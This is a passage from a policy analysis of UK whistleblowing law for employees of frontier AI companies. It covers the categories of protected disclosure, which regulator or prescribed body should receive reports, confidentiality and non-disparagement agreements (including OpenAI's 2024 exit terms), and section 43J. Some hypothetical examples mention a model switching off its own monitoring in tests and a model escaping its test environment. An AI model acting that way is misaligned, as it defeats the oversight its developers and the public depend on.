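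The Act deals worst with weak security and loss of control, the concerns closest to the national security and infrastructure risks in the consultation. The crime category helps with attacks that have already happened. LBC reports that Burnham said AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. An employee who learned that her company's model had helped the attackers could report a crime, but if she had noticed a month earlier that the model would help anyone attack a government department, she would have had to argue that a crime was likely.

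### Three drafting options

According to Littler Mendelson, the government's question is whether to expand the categories or clarify them. Ministers could clarify them by issuing guidance saying that they already cover AI risk. Parliament could expand them by adding a general category for serious risks to public safety or national security, or one limited to catastrophic risks from AI.

Suppose a security engineer in the London office of a frontier AI company finds that several hundred people at an outside supplier can copy the weights of the company's best model, and that nobody records who does. The model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. She has no evidence that anyone has taken the weights or plans to.

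Guidance would be the quickest option, because it needs no legislation. Stephenson Harwood notes that the government's online guidance already gives examples of types of wrongdoing, so officials would only have to add some about AI. If they listed weak protection of model weights, the engineer would probably feel safer about reporting it. LawAI argues that publicity about a clear new law can bring people forward even if an older law already protected them, and good guidance might have some of the same effect. But guidance does not bind a tribunal. If the company dismissed the engineer, its lawyers could still argue that she had shown neither a likely theft nor a likely danger to anyone, and she might lose despite doing what the government had told her was safe. Parliament has already rejected this approach once, when it added sexual harassment to the list instead of relying on the older categories.

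A general category would protect her if she reasonably believed that the weak controls created a serious risk to public safety or national security. It would not protect a colleague who found the same weakness around a model that sorts customer emails, since losing that model would harm only the company. The category would apply to every industry, so it would also help an engineer who found that outsiders could get into a water company's control systems. The Act would still exclude staff of the intelligence services and disclosures that are themselves crimes, so the new category would not protect the publication of state secrets.

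If Parliament added "public safety" to "health or safety" but kept the words "likely to be endangered", the engineer would face the same argument about Kraus. The category should instead refer to the existence of a serious risk. Bullock and Arnold cite a 2025 Colorado bill that would have done this by protecting employees who reported activities posing "a substantial risk to public safety or security", even if the developer had complied with every law.

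An AI-specific category would remove any doubt that the Act covers AI, but a high threshold could exclude the engineer. If Parliament copied California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, an attack on one hospital might fall far short of it. Copying California's exclusion of cyberattacks that a person directs would also rule out the attacks a thief would be most likely to carry out. The category would still protect the employee who found that a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, but she already has the strongest claim under existing law.

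In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, Ganz and Koch (2026) accept a threshold of this size only as a second choice. They would prefer the law to cover dangers to public safety, health or national security, however the harm comes about. Removing California's list of ways harm must occur would help the engineer with the cyberattack problem, but not with the casualty threshold. A general category, with AI examples in the guidance, would protect her better than the other two options and would not need rewriting each time researchers found a new kind of danger.

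### The dispute over breadth

LawAI and AIWI both want the law to protect workers who report serious dangers, even when the company has broken no rule. LawAI sees whistleblower laws as a cheap way for the government to gather information, and on that view it makes little sense to protect only reports of violations.

Critics can fairly complain that "serious risk" is vague, because companies and workers both want to know in advance which reports the law protects. Sayidali and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the AIWI guide, reply that American law has for decades protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. In Chambers v Department of the Interior (2008), the head of the US Park Police had warned publicly that she had too few officers. The appeal court said that judges should consider how likely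 the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. British tribunals could use similar factors, which would let a very grave danger count at a lower probability than a minor one. But the American court also said that the law should not protect warnings about harm that would occur only in speculative or improbable conditions, so a company could use this test against a worker who warns of a distant loss of control.

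The reasonable belief standard eases this problem for workers without making the words any clearer. After Babula, an employee who misjudges the meaning of "serious risk" can still be protected if her reading was sensible. The employer then bears more of the uncertainty, because it has to be careful about punishing anyone whose report might qualify. This is a burden, but a company can usually avoid it by not punishing people for reporting dangers.

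A harder objection is that two well-qualified researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to release. The Society for Computers & Law reports that frontier companies also apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Ganz and Koch suggest protecting a belief that a reasonable person with similar expertise would share. British law is already close to this. In Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board (2012), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that a tribunal should consider what the worker knew, so a death that would alarm a layman might give a surgeon no good reason to suspect negligence.

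Expertise therefore makes weak reports by specialists easier to reject. It does not help much when specialists disagree, because both sides may hold a reasonable belief. Eminent scientists disagree so widely about whether AI will escape human control that almost any view could count as reasonable. The requirement to disclose information is a better test here. A researcher who writes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has given an opinion about the future, even if many professors agree with her. If she writes that a particular model switched off its own monitoring in three of 20 tests, and that the company plans to release it on Friday, a regulator can check what she says.

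The last objection is that a broad category would protect people who have merely lost an argument at work. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* observes that large technology projects always produce internal disagreement over safety and ethics, and that companies sometimes dispute whether a critic is a whistleblower or just a disgruntled employee. Suppose a team leader wants six weeks to test a model and her director allows three. She may reasonably believe three weeks is dangerously short, even if the director reasonably believes it is enough.

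Safety staff raise dangers as part of their ordinary work. A reasonable belief test alone does not distinguish these reports from whistleblowing, and the law probably should not distinguish them at all. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect such reports explicitly, so that employers cannot say an employee was "merely doing their job". The 1996 Act has no exception for routine reports, and section 43L can protect a worker who tells her employer something it already knows. A team leader who objects to a shorter schedule should be protected if she explains what it leaves out and why that creates a serious risk, but probably not if she says only that the company is rushing.

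Protection would not give her a veto over the release. The director could read her report, disagree and keep to three weeks. He could also criticise her for carelessly getting the test results wrong, if that was his real reason, but he could not remove her from the team for writing the report. LawAI suggests that if companies fear for their trade secrets, the law could limit this broader protection to reports made to a secure government office. That would ease some of the concern about breadth, but only if the office had staff who could tell a serious warning from an ordinary quarrel about deadlines.

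## Which regulator should receive reports

Britain has no secure government office for receiving reports about AI. An employee of a frontier AI company who wants to report a concern to an outside authority has to choose from a list of more than 90 prescribed persons, which ministers compiled with other industries in mind. Ministers could add a name to the list within weeks, but finding a recipient that understands the technology and has the power to act on reports is much harder.

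### How a body joins the list

Section 43F of the 1996 Act lets a minister prescribe a recipient by order, without a new Act of Parliament. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* lists the recipients and the matters that workers may report to each. A worker who makes a reasonable mistake about a regulator's remit can still be protected, but one who reports to an unlisted body must meet the stricter conditions for telling an outsider.

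The Security Industry Authority (SIA), which licenses security guards and door staff, is a recent addition to the list of prescribed persons. The SIA (2026) had asked ministers to close the gap. A minister signed the order on 28 April 2026 and it went before Parliament on 1 May, according to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026). It took effect on 2 June, five weeks after signing. It needed no bill, because orders of this type become law unless either House votes against them. Such changes are routine. An order in 2022 added seven recipients and altered the remits of six others, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022).

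Most recipients are regulators. An older government guide, *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, explains that ministers have usually chosen bodies with "an authoritative or oversight relationship with their sector", but the law does not require this. The 2026 order also added CIISA (2026), an independent standards body for film, television, music and theatre, which can now receive concerns about the standards it publishes. The NSPCC, a children's charity, is on the list too. Ministers could therefore add AISI even though it is not a regulator.

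Adding a regulator to the list changes the worker's legal position far more than the regulator's. The regulator gains no power to demand documents and no money for staff. It can use whatever powers it has under other laws, but it does not have to. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, says in its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* that it accepts disclosures within its remit and "may act on this information". Most recipients must state in their annual reports how many disclosures they decided to act on and what kind of action they took. They can rarely help a worker whose employer has retaliated, which surprised some of the whistleblowers Grant Thornton interviewed.

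### AI concerns and the current list

In April 2026, the order named neither AISI nor the science and technology secretary. It named the business secretary, whose department now covers science as well, but only for company fraud and misconduct, consumer safety and trade sanctions. Consumer safety might cover a chatbot that harms its own users, but it would be much harder to apply to a model that helps one user attack somebody else. The June order also changed the remits of some existing recipients, according to govukdiff (2025), a site that tracks changes to government web pages, so a worker should check the latest version before reporting.

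The table shows which AI concerns the April list could cover.

| Recipient | Remit on the list | AI concerns that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Data protection and freedom of information law | Unlawful use of personal data in training; a model that reproduces personal data; an agent that copies private records |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Networks, broadcasting and services under the Online Safety Act 2023 | Illegal content from an AI tool that is part of a regulated online service |
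| Competition and Markets Authority | Goods and services that harm consumers' interests; competition | False advertising about safety tests; abuse of market power |
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Health and safety of workers and the public, in the industries HSE inspects | Danger to the public from a company that HSE inspects |
| Local councils | Health and safety in the workplaces they inspect; consumer protection law | Danger to the public from a company that the council inspects; false advertising |
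| Health secretary | Protecting the public in England from disease and other dangers to health | A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon |

HSE may well be the wrong place to report the skipped biological weapons test, because councils enforce health and safety law in most offices under regulations made in 1998. If the London researcher works in an office block in Camden, she would probably have to report it to Camden Council, whose inspectors deal mostly with places such as shops and restaurants.

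The health secretary may be a better choice. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says in its guide to the list that workers can report public health matters directly to the UK Health Security Agency, which handles them for the health secretary. The agency employs specialists in dangerous diseases, who would at least understand what the test was for. But there is no obvious precedent for a report about an AI model, and the agency cannot stop a company from selling a model.

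The researcher could also tell an MP. The order prescribes every MP for any matter elsewhere on the list, including danger to the public from people's work. Her MP could question a minister but could not inspect the company's records.

Several of the most important concerns have no clear recipient. A report about poor protection of model weights could go to the Information Commissioner if the model had memorised personal data, but nobody on the list deals with the theft of a dangerous model. The entries on cyber security cover particular services such as energy and drinking water. The National Crime Agency investigates serious hacking, but its entry covers only bribery, money laundering and terrorism law. An OpenAI employee in London who wanted to report the Medicare breach would have found no listed recipient for the hacking unless the agent had also taken personal data. There would probably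 be no listed recipient either for a report that a model had escaped from its test environment but done nothing else.

Grant Thornton's review recorded the same gap. According to some of the whistleblowers it interviewed and some of the literature it covered, technology, retail, construction and manufacturing had no specific prescribed person. The interviews took place in 2023 and Grant Thornton did not adopt these views as its own, but readers can confirm this one by checking the order. The gap matters more in AI than in the other three sectors. A factory worker who finds an unguarded machine can go to HSE, because general safety law covers the hazard even though manufacturing doesn't have its own regulator. No general regulator covers weak security or loss of control at an AI company.

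The review also found that public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96% of the disclosures that prescribed persons counted in their annual reports. In each of these sectors, one large, well-known body received most of the reports. This is consistent with the idea that having a familiar recipient encourages people to report, but it does not prove it, because the data have problems and these sectors employ many people. *Appendices A to K*, published with the review, include creating more sector-specific prescribed persons among the changes people suggested.

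### The "substantially true" requirement

A worker who reports to a prescribed person instead of her employer must also reasonably believe that her information, and any allegation she makes, is substantially true.

Suppose an engineer notices that four days of access logs for a model's weights are missing, and suspects that a manager deleted them to hide a theft. If ministers had prescribed a recipient for reports on this subject, she could safely report the missing logs, because she had looked for them. To add her suspicion about the manager, she would need reasonable grounds to think it was true, not just possible. This requirement encourages her to leave out the suspicion, even though it would give an investigator a place to start.

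Reporting second-hand information is riskier still. In Barton v Royal Borough of Greenwich (2015), a council employee told the Information Commissioner about a colleague's claim that a manager had emailed large amounts of personal data to her home. The tribunal found that he did not reasonably believe the claim was substantially true, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed his appeal. AI companies often limit sensitive information to the team that needs it, so their employees may have to rely on what colleagues tell them.

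The government is asking whether to remove the requirement. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026), one reason is that workers who fear retaliation may not want to raise a concern inside the company first. Stephenson Harwood adds that the government wants to know whether the higher threshold puts workers off and makes the law needlessly complicated.

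The main objection is that regulators would have to handle more weak reports. Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing: Government Consults On A Major Shake-up* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns of "more speculative allegations" and a greater burden on regulators. According to Littler Mendelson, the government also acknowledges that the change could affect how employers manage disputes. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might send a regulator a weak allegation and later claim that she was dismissed for making it.

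This could happen, but she can already do the same by emailing the allegation to her manager, where the lower standard applies. She would still have to show that her belief was reasonable and that the disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal. The EU Directive applies the same standard of belief whether the worker reports to her employer or to an authority. British law makes it harder to get protection for telling a regulator than for telling an employer, even though a regulator can check an allegation confidentially before it harms the company.

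The burden on officials is a better argument in AI than elsewhere, because few officials could assess a technical report. But a specialist could probably dismiss a baseless report after one conversation, and nobody can follow up a report that a worker was too nervous to send. The government should remove the requirement, though this alone would not help the engineer much, because she would still need a listed recipient for a report about model weights.

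### Four possible recipients

Ministers could by order prescribe AISI or a secretary of state, or widen the remit of an existing regulator. Parliament could instead create a new body, which would need an Act to give it powers over companies.

| Option | Legal power to act | Technical skill | Confidentiality | Independence from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None; it can ask questions, test models with consent and warn ministers | The strongest in government | Has experience with secret test results | Weak, because companies control its access to models |
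| Secretary of state | Cannot stop a release; can press the company and propose a law | Would rely on AISI | Government security, but political advisers may see reports | Mixed; the government wants the companies' cooperation |
| Existing regulator | Strong within its own field | Some AI knowledge, but little experience of testing frontier models | Existing channels and legal duties of secrecy | Strong |
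| New body | Whatever Parliament gives it | Would have to recruit scarce specialists | Parliament could set strict rules | Strong if it has secure funding |

A secretary of state would be a conventional choice, since the list already includes several. Ministers can bring a warning to the prime minister or another government faster than any regulator. But a minister who is trying to persuade AI companies to cooperate voluntarily, as Burnham's government is, may not want to accuse one of them of hiding a test result. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says ministers do not have to publish annual figures on the disclosures they receive, so outsiders would also struggle to tell whether reports led to anything.

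An existing regulator would be more independent. The Information Commissioner's staff, for instance, commit an offence if they reveal confidential information about a business without lawful authority. The *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2023* is also a precedent for widening a regulator's remit. It added services under the Online Safety Act to Ofcom's entry, but Parliament had already chosen Ofcom to enforce that Act. The SIA expects a similar extension when it begins to enforce Martyn's Law, which covers protecting public venues from terrorism, in spring 2027. In both cases the regulator's powers come from an Act of Parliament, and the list of prescribed persons only helps workers to report breaches. If ministers only added model weights to the Information Commissioner's entry, the Commissioner could receive the engineer's report but could still enforce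 only data protection and freedom of information law.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) comes closest to having a useful enforcement power. Its inspectors can issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity that risks serious injury, and it already has specialists in dangerous microbes. If section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act covers what an AI model tells its users, an inspector could in principle order a company to stop selling the model. That reading of the Act is untested, and few inspectors would try to enforce it against one of the world's richest companies without clearer authority from Parliament.

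A new body could have the power to demand records, interview staff and delay a release, and a levy on the companies could pay for it. This would probably be the best long-term answer, but Parliament would have to agree on the powers first. The new body would also compete for staff with AISI and with the companies, which can pay far more. If it hired most of AISI's testers, it might weaken the country's testing programme. Giving AISI statutory powers would avoid this, though the people who test models in cooperation with a company would then work alongside the people who investigate it.

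### AISI's dependence on voluntary access

AISI's staff would understand the London researcher's report at once, and might know from their own tests whether the model was dangerous. But if AISI used her report to challenge the company, the company could refuse to share its next model, and AISI would lose much of its ability to do its main job. Officials could worry about this even if the company never threatened it. The researcher might also worry that AISI staff who work closely with her managers would reveal her name to them.

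This is a good reason not to make AISI the only recipient, but a much weaker reason to leave it off the list. AISI sees only what companies choose to show it, so it needs insiders more than a regulator that can demand documents does. If a company gave AISI an older version of a model, or left out the worst test results, an employee might be the only person who could tell AISI. Companies also have a reason not to cut AISI off, because if one stopped cooperating soon after an awkward question, ministers would have a strong argument for making access compulsory.

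AISI's regular contact with the companies could help to protect a source. If HSE suddenly asked for the biological test logs for one model, the company would guess that somebody had talked, and perhaps who. AISI could ask for the same logs as part of its usual testing. Prescribing AISI would get a warning to people who understand it, but if the company refused to hand over the logs, AISI could not compel it and could only warn ministers, who have no power to stop the sale either.

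AISI could reduce the conflict of interest by having a small team that does not negotiate access receive the reports and keep the worker's identity from the testers. The team could refer evidence of a breach to a regulator with powers, such as the Information Commissioner for a data breach. AISI could also publish how often companies refuse its requests, which would make it harder for a company to punish AISI without anyone noticing.

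AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could prescribe the secretary of state for serious risks from frontier AI and arrange for AISI to receive the reports. The health secretary's entry in the list of prescribed persons already works this way for the UK Health Security Agency and the medicines regulator. Ministers' exemption from annual reporting should not apply to these disclosures. The figures would need to be published with care, because there are so few frontier companies that even a small number could indicate which one was involved.

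Adding frontier AI risks to the list would also let workers report them to any of the 650 MPs, who can receive reports on any matter it covers. This would give workers who distrust AISI another choice, and MPs can raise a matter in Parliament if officials ignore it. But MPs' offices are poorly suited to storing dangerous details, such as how a model helps make a nerve agent, so the government would need to tell MPs how to pass such material to AISI securely.

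This arrangement is the best change ministers could make without an Act. It gives workers an expert recipient for their reports within weeks. It does not solve the lack of power, so if Parliament later creates a frontier AI regulator, that regulator should take over the investigations.

### The Office of the Whistleblower

Campaigners want a broader body, an independent Office of the Whistleblower covering every industry. Slaughter and May trace a series of private members' bills on reform (bills from individual MPs or peers instead of the government). One, introduced in December 2024, sought to create an independent body that would protect whistleblowers and manage their cases. In July 2025 peers debated an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill that would have put the Office first among those to whom a worker could make a disclosure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights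 Bill Debate* (2025). The amendment did not become law.

*Whistleblowing: Your Questions Answered!* (2025), an article by a supporter of the campaign in the student newspaper Wessex Scene, describes the Office's powers under one version of the bill. The Office could inspect documents and question people connected with a complaint. It could issue "Action Notices" to reduce delays in legal cases, and it would fund itself from penalties.

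Unlike AISI, officials with these powers could inspect documents to find out whether anyone ran the test, and they would not need to stay on good terms with the company. The London researcher would also know where to go without studying 90 remits. But a general office would receive complaints from hospitals, banks and building sites, and it would be unlikely to employ people who could judge a biological weapons test, so it would need AISI's advice on most technical reports. If penalties funded the Office, it would also gain most from cases that end in a fine, while the most useful AI reports may concern dangers where no rule has been broken.

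The government is consulting on an independent body but does not think one is necessary, according to National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*. To help workers find the right recipient, the consultation considers either a government body that would receive and forward disclosures or an AI-assisted tool that would guide workers through the list of recipients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the government prefers the tool.

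The tool is a sensible idea for most workers. Grant Thornton heard that people often struggle to identify the correct prescribed person, and that the confusion can cause delay or leave them without protection. A nurse who is unsure whether to contact the hospital regulator or her professional body could get an answer in a minute. But the tool can only direct people to recipients that exist, and no prescribed person covers weak protection of model weights, so the engineer would still have nowhere to report it.

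The tool would also create a specific risk for AI workers. If the government built it on a frontier company's model, a worker could end up describing a confidential safety failure to her own employer's product. Even if another company made the model, typing the details into the tool probably would not count as a disclosure to a prescribed person. The tool should ask only for the type of concern and the industry, and it should warn people not to enter anything confidential.

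A forwarding body would avoid some of these problems, since a trained official could ask questions and choose the recipient. Ministers would also have to prescribe that body, so that workers were protected from the moment they contacted it. More people would see the report with each transfer, which matters when it contains details of a weapon, so reports about frontier AI would be safer if they went straight to specialists.

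### Contact, feedback and hazardous information

New York offers a useful comparison. In 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert urging people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through her office's secure and confidential portal. Mondaq lists the laws she could use. New York's data security law already lets her act against companies that protect personal data badly, and she can bring civil claims over hacking under a federal statute. From January 2027 she can also sue companies that breach the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly.

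A New York employee who reports that her company has hidden a safety incident will reach an office that can sue the company. AISI could quickly open a portal like New York's, but it would have none of the attorney general's powers. New York's advantage is smaller if the danger breaks no law, because the attorney general would have little to enforce and would probably need outside experts to judge how serious the danger was. The attorney general also publicly invited reports, which costs almost nothing. A similar invitation from the British government would help employees who are unsure whether it wants to hear from them.

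A portal needs to let officials and workers keep talking after the first message. An anonymous letter about a missing test may be useless if officials can't ask which model it concerns. The EU AI Office's encrypted tool allows follow-up questions without revealing the sender's name, and a British recipient should offer the same. The SIA redesigned its online form when it joined the list, so that reports would include the information its investigators need. Grant Thornton found that practice varied greatly among prescribed persons and that some of their methods could increase the risk of exposing a whistleblower. If a whistleblower works in a team of six, repeating one sentence of their report to the company could identify them.

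British law does not entitle a worker to feedback from a prescribed person. A good regulator would acknowledge her report within a few days and later tell her whether it had investigated, referred the matter elsewhere or closed the case. It could do this without revealing its findings. She needs this information because, if she later goes to a newspaper, a tribunal will consider what the regulator did, or might reasonably have done, about her report.

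Reports containing hazardous information need stricter handling rules than most regulators have had. An employee may want to attach a model's answers to prove that it gives expert help with a nerve agent. If she sends them through an ordinary web form, the regulator will have a copy of the instructions on its normal computer system. She may also worry about breaking the law, since possessing information useful to terrorists without a reasonable excuse can be a crime, and a disclosure that is itself a crime does not qualify for protection. Reporting a danger to the authorities would very likely be a reasonable excuse, but she should not have to rely on that.

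The recipient could avoid most of this by asking for a short description first: which model, what kind of danger, when the company found it and where the evidence is. If the details were necessary, a specialist with security clearance could then arrange a meeting or a secure transfer. They often would not be, because AISI could run its own test if it had access to the model. Whistleblowers should never need to send model weights.

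Much of the evidence will be in California, even when the worker is in London. Grant Thornton heard that international concerns are difficult to handle because authorities have poor or non-existent arrangements for working together. AISI, or any other recipient, would need agreements with the attorneys general of California and New York and with the EU AI Office about what each may share. The recipient should also ask the worker before passing on anything that could identify her, since a foreign authority may be bound by different confidentiality rules and her employer may be headquartered in that authority's jurisdiction.

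## Confidentiality agreements, company shares and disclosure to the public

A frontier AI worker who knows which official to tell may still stay silent because of her contract. She has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company may ask her to sign stricter terms when she leaves. It may also have some control over the shares that make up much of her savings. British law voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure, but she can rarely be sure that this covers the terms she signed.

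### How the terms deter people

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from revealing the company's non-public information, which includes almost everything a safety researcher knows about an unreleased model. If she reveals a test result, the company can dismiss her, claim damages or ask a court for an injunction forbidding publication. The agreement does not stop her from giving opinions about public information.

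A non-disparagement clause forbids a former employee from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company skipped a test of whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, and a journalist asks a former member of the testing team how serious this is. If she has signed such a clause, she might breach it by calling the decision reckless. If she stays silent, the public loses the opinion of one of the few people who understand the test.

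A threat to her shares can be more frightening than either. Shares "vest" when an employee has worked long enough to earn them. Suppose the London researcher earns £150,000 a year and has vested shares worth £900,000. To win damages for a breach of confidence, the company would have to prove its case in court. If it has the power to cancel her shares, it can take the equivalent of six years' salary from her without going to court, and she would have to sue to get it back. Many people would keep quiet even if they thought they would win.

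### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed OpenAI's exit terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, days after two prominent researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she described an agreement that barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

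The secrecy about the agreement itself may have been the worst part. If a former employee praises a company or says nothing about it, outsiders assume that she has no serious complaint, because she is forbidden to tell them that she agreed not to criticise it.

Sam Altman replied the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

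Vox then published leaked documents that made Altman's explanation harder to accept. His signature was on company papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The documents also showed that the company put pressure on people who were leaving. In two cases, it sent them long, complicated exit papers that expired after seven days. When one person asked for more time to get legal advice, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity. Altman may have been telling the truth, since chief executives do sign papers they have not read closely, but somebody at OpenAI had designed these terms and was using them.

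On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, but kept the terms where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not said it was contacting everyone, and that people still under the agreement could not say so. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had left out its critics on purpose, and there is no evidence that it did.

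In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording alone. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering firm, $130,000 over a confidentiality clause, although it knew of no one the clause had silenced. The OpenAI complaint does not seem to have led to any public penalty.

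OpenAI's main defence was that it had never used its power to cancel equity. This matters to the people who kept their shares, but it is a weak answer to the complaint about free speech, because the company never has to carry out the threat if everybody signs and stays silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, could speak about the terms only because he was willing to risk his shares. Nobody knows how many of his colleagues had something to say but stayed silent to protect theirs.

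### Terms at leading companies since 2024

Exit agreements are private, so outsiders know only part of what companies now ask staff to sign. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that some of the company's past agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, but that it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. That October the company added a similar promise to its published safety policy and said staff could reveal that any such clause existed. This is a good policy, but Anthropic can change it.

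Meta has shown that a company may still enforce a non-disparagement clause years after an employee signs it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed one when she left in 2017. In March 2025, as her critical memoir *Careless People* came out, an American arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and to stop disparaging the company. A British MP later told the Commons that each breach could cost her $50,000. Her publisher had made no such promise and went on selling the book. The book is mostly not about AI safety, but a safety researcher at Meta who had signed similar terms would have good reason to worry.

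Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some of its staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year after they resigned, while continuing to pay them. These terms lengthen the time a critic depends on the company for her income, though they do not forbid criticism.

The best evidence for 2026 is what former employees told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives. Their accounts suggest that the problem did not end when OpenAI backed down, but they do not show how common the terms are or which companies use the harshest ones.

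### Section 43J and its limits

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any term that "purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. It covers employment contracts and settlement agreements, including promises not to bring legal proceedings. If the London researcher promised on leaving never to criticise her employer, and then made a protected disclosure to a regulator, the company could not enforce the promise against her for that disclosure, even if she had accepted payment in return and a solicitor had advised her on the terms.

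Section 43J has no effect on the rest of the promise. The researcher could tell the regulator that nobody ran the test, but her company could still enforce the clause if she told a podcast that its managers were reckless. The section therefore does little to provide the freedom to criticise that the "Right to Warn" letter called for.

An employee's contract may forbid all disclosure, and section 43J does not require the company to mention any exception for protected disclosures. If the employee speaks anyway and a tribunal later decides that the disclosure was not protected, the clause was valid all along and the employee has breached it.

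Section 43J may also fail to cover share plans. It applies to an agreement between a worker and "his employer", but a researcher in London may work for a British subsidiary and receive her shares under a separate agreement with the American parent. The parent could argue that it is not her employer, so the section does not apply. It could also argue that a term cancelling her shares does not "preclude" disclosure, because she can still speak if she accepts losing them. A tribunal might well reject this second argument, since a £900,000 penalty would preclude disclosure for most people, but the Act could easily have been clearer.

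If the subsidiary itself cancelled her shares because of a protected disclosure, she could claim under section 47B, since losing them is plainly a detriment. A claim against the parent would be harder, because she might have to show that it acted as the subsidiary's agent.

A company can also punish the researcher without using a forfeiture clause. Many technology companies give staff new shares each year at their discretion. While a company is private, its employees can usually sell shares only when it arranges a sale, and it may decide who takes part. The leaked OpenAI documents also gave the company this power. The researcher could keep every share she had earned and still be unable to sell any. In Braganza v BP Shipping (2015), the Supreme Court held that an employer must exercise a contractual discretion rationally and in good faith. Deliberately leaving someone out because of a protected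 disclosure would also be a detriment. For either claim, she would need to find out why the company left her out, and it might have given no reasons.

Since the 1996 Act applies whatever law the contract names, the greater danger is that the company sues the researcher or starts an arbitration in California, where the judge or arbitrator might not apply section 43J. English courts can sometimes prevent this. In Samengo-Turner v Marsh & McLennan (2007), a group of companies sued three London brokers in New York over bonuses paid under an agreement that named New York law and courts. The Court of Appeal treated the bonus agreement as part of the brokers' employment contracts and ordered the companies to stop. The Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982 now contains similar rules on where an employer may sue. But the researcher would have to pay lawyers to get such an order, and an arbitration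 clause would complicate her argument.

### The reform of non-disclosure agreements

The UK's new restrictions on confidentiality agreements mainly concern harassment and discrimination rather than AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds section 202A to the Employment Rights Act 1996. This section will void any term that stops a worker from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, or from discussing how the employer responded. *Employment Rights Act 2025*, a guide from Crossland Solicitors, gives September 2027 as the start date and says that the rule will not apply to existing agreements. Thompsons Solicitors stress that the rule does not ban confidentiality clauses entirely.

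The government consulted on the details from April to July 2026. Employers will still be able to make "excepted agreements". According to Mondaq's *Government Consultation On The Misuse Of NDAs In Workplace Sexual Harassment*, the proposed conditions include that the worker has had independent legal advice, has said she prefers confidentiality and has 14 days to change her mind. The agreement could cover only past conduct, and might have to expire after a set time. She could still talk to certain people, such as her lawyer and close family. The Department for Business & Trade's *Victims of workplace abuse will no longer be silenced* says the new rules will also protect witnesses, and that the government may later extend them to agency workers and the self-employed.

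From September 2027, a researcher who signs an ordinary exit agreement will be able to tell a newspaper that her manager harassed her. To tell the newspaper that the same manager released a model without a biological weapons test, she will still have to meet the full requirements of Part IVA. Parliament could extend section 202A to safety concerns, but it should not simply copy the wording. An account of harassment rarely helps anyone build a weapon, while an account of a dangerous model might, so the law can reasonably distinguish between recipients. Several of the proposed conditions would also work well for safety concerns. A 14-day cooling-off period would have helped the people OpenAI gave seven days, and a rule limiting confidentiality agreements to past conduct would prevent a company from buying silence about models it has not yet built.

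The 2026 whistleblowing consultation does not seem to fill this gap. The changes to disclosure routes that Stephenson Harwood and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe concern regulators and trade unions, not the press or confidentiality clauses.

### When the employer and the regulator do nothing

Suppose the London researcher waits a month for the head of safety to answer her email, then reports the missing test to the UK Health Security Agency. Two months later, with the company still selling the model, an official replies that the agency has no power over AI models and has closed the case.

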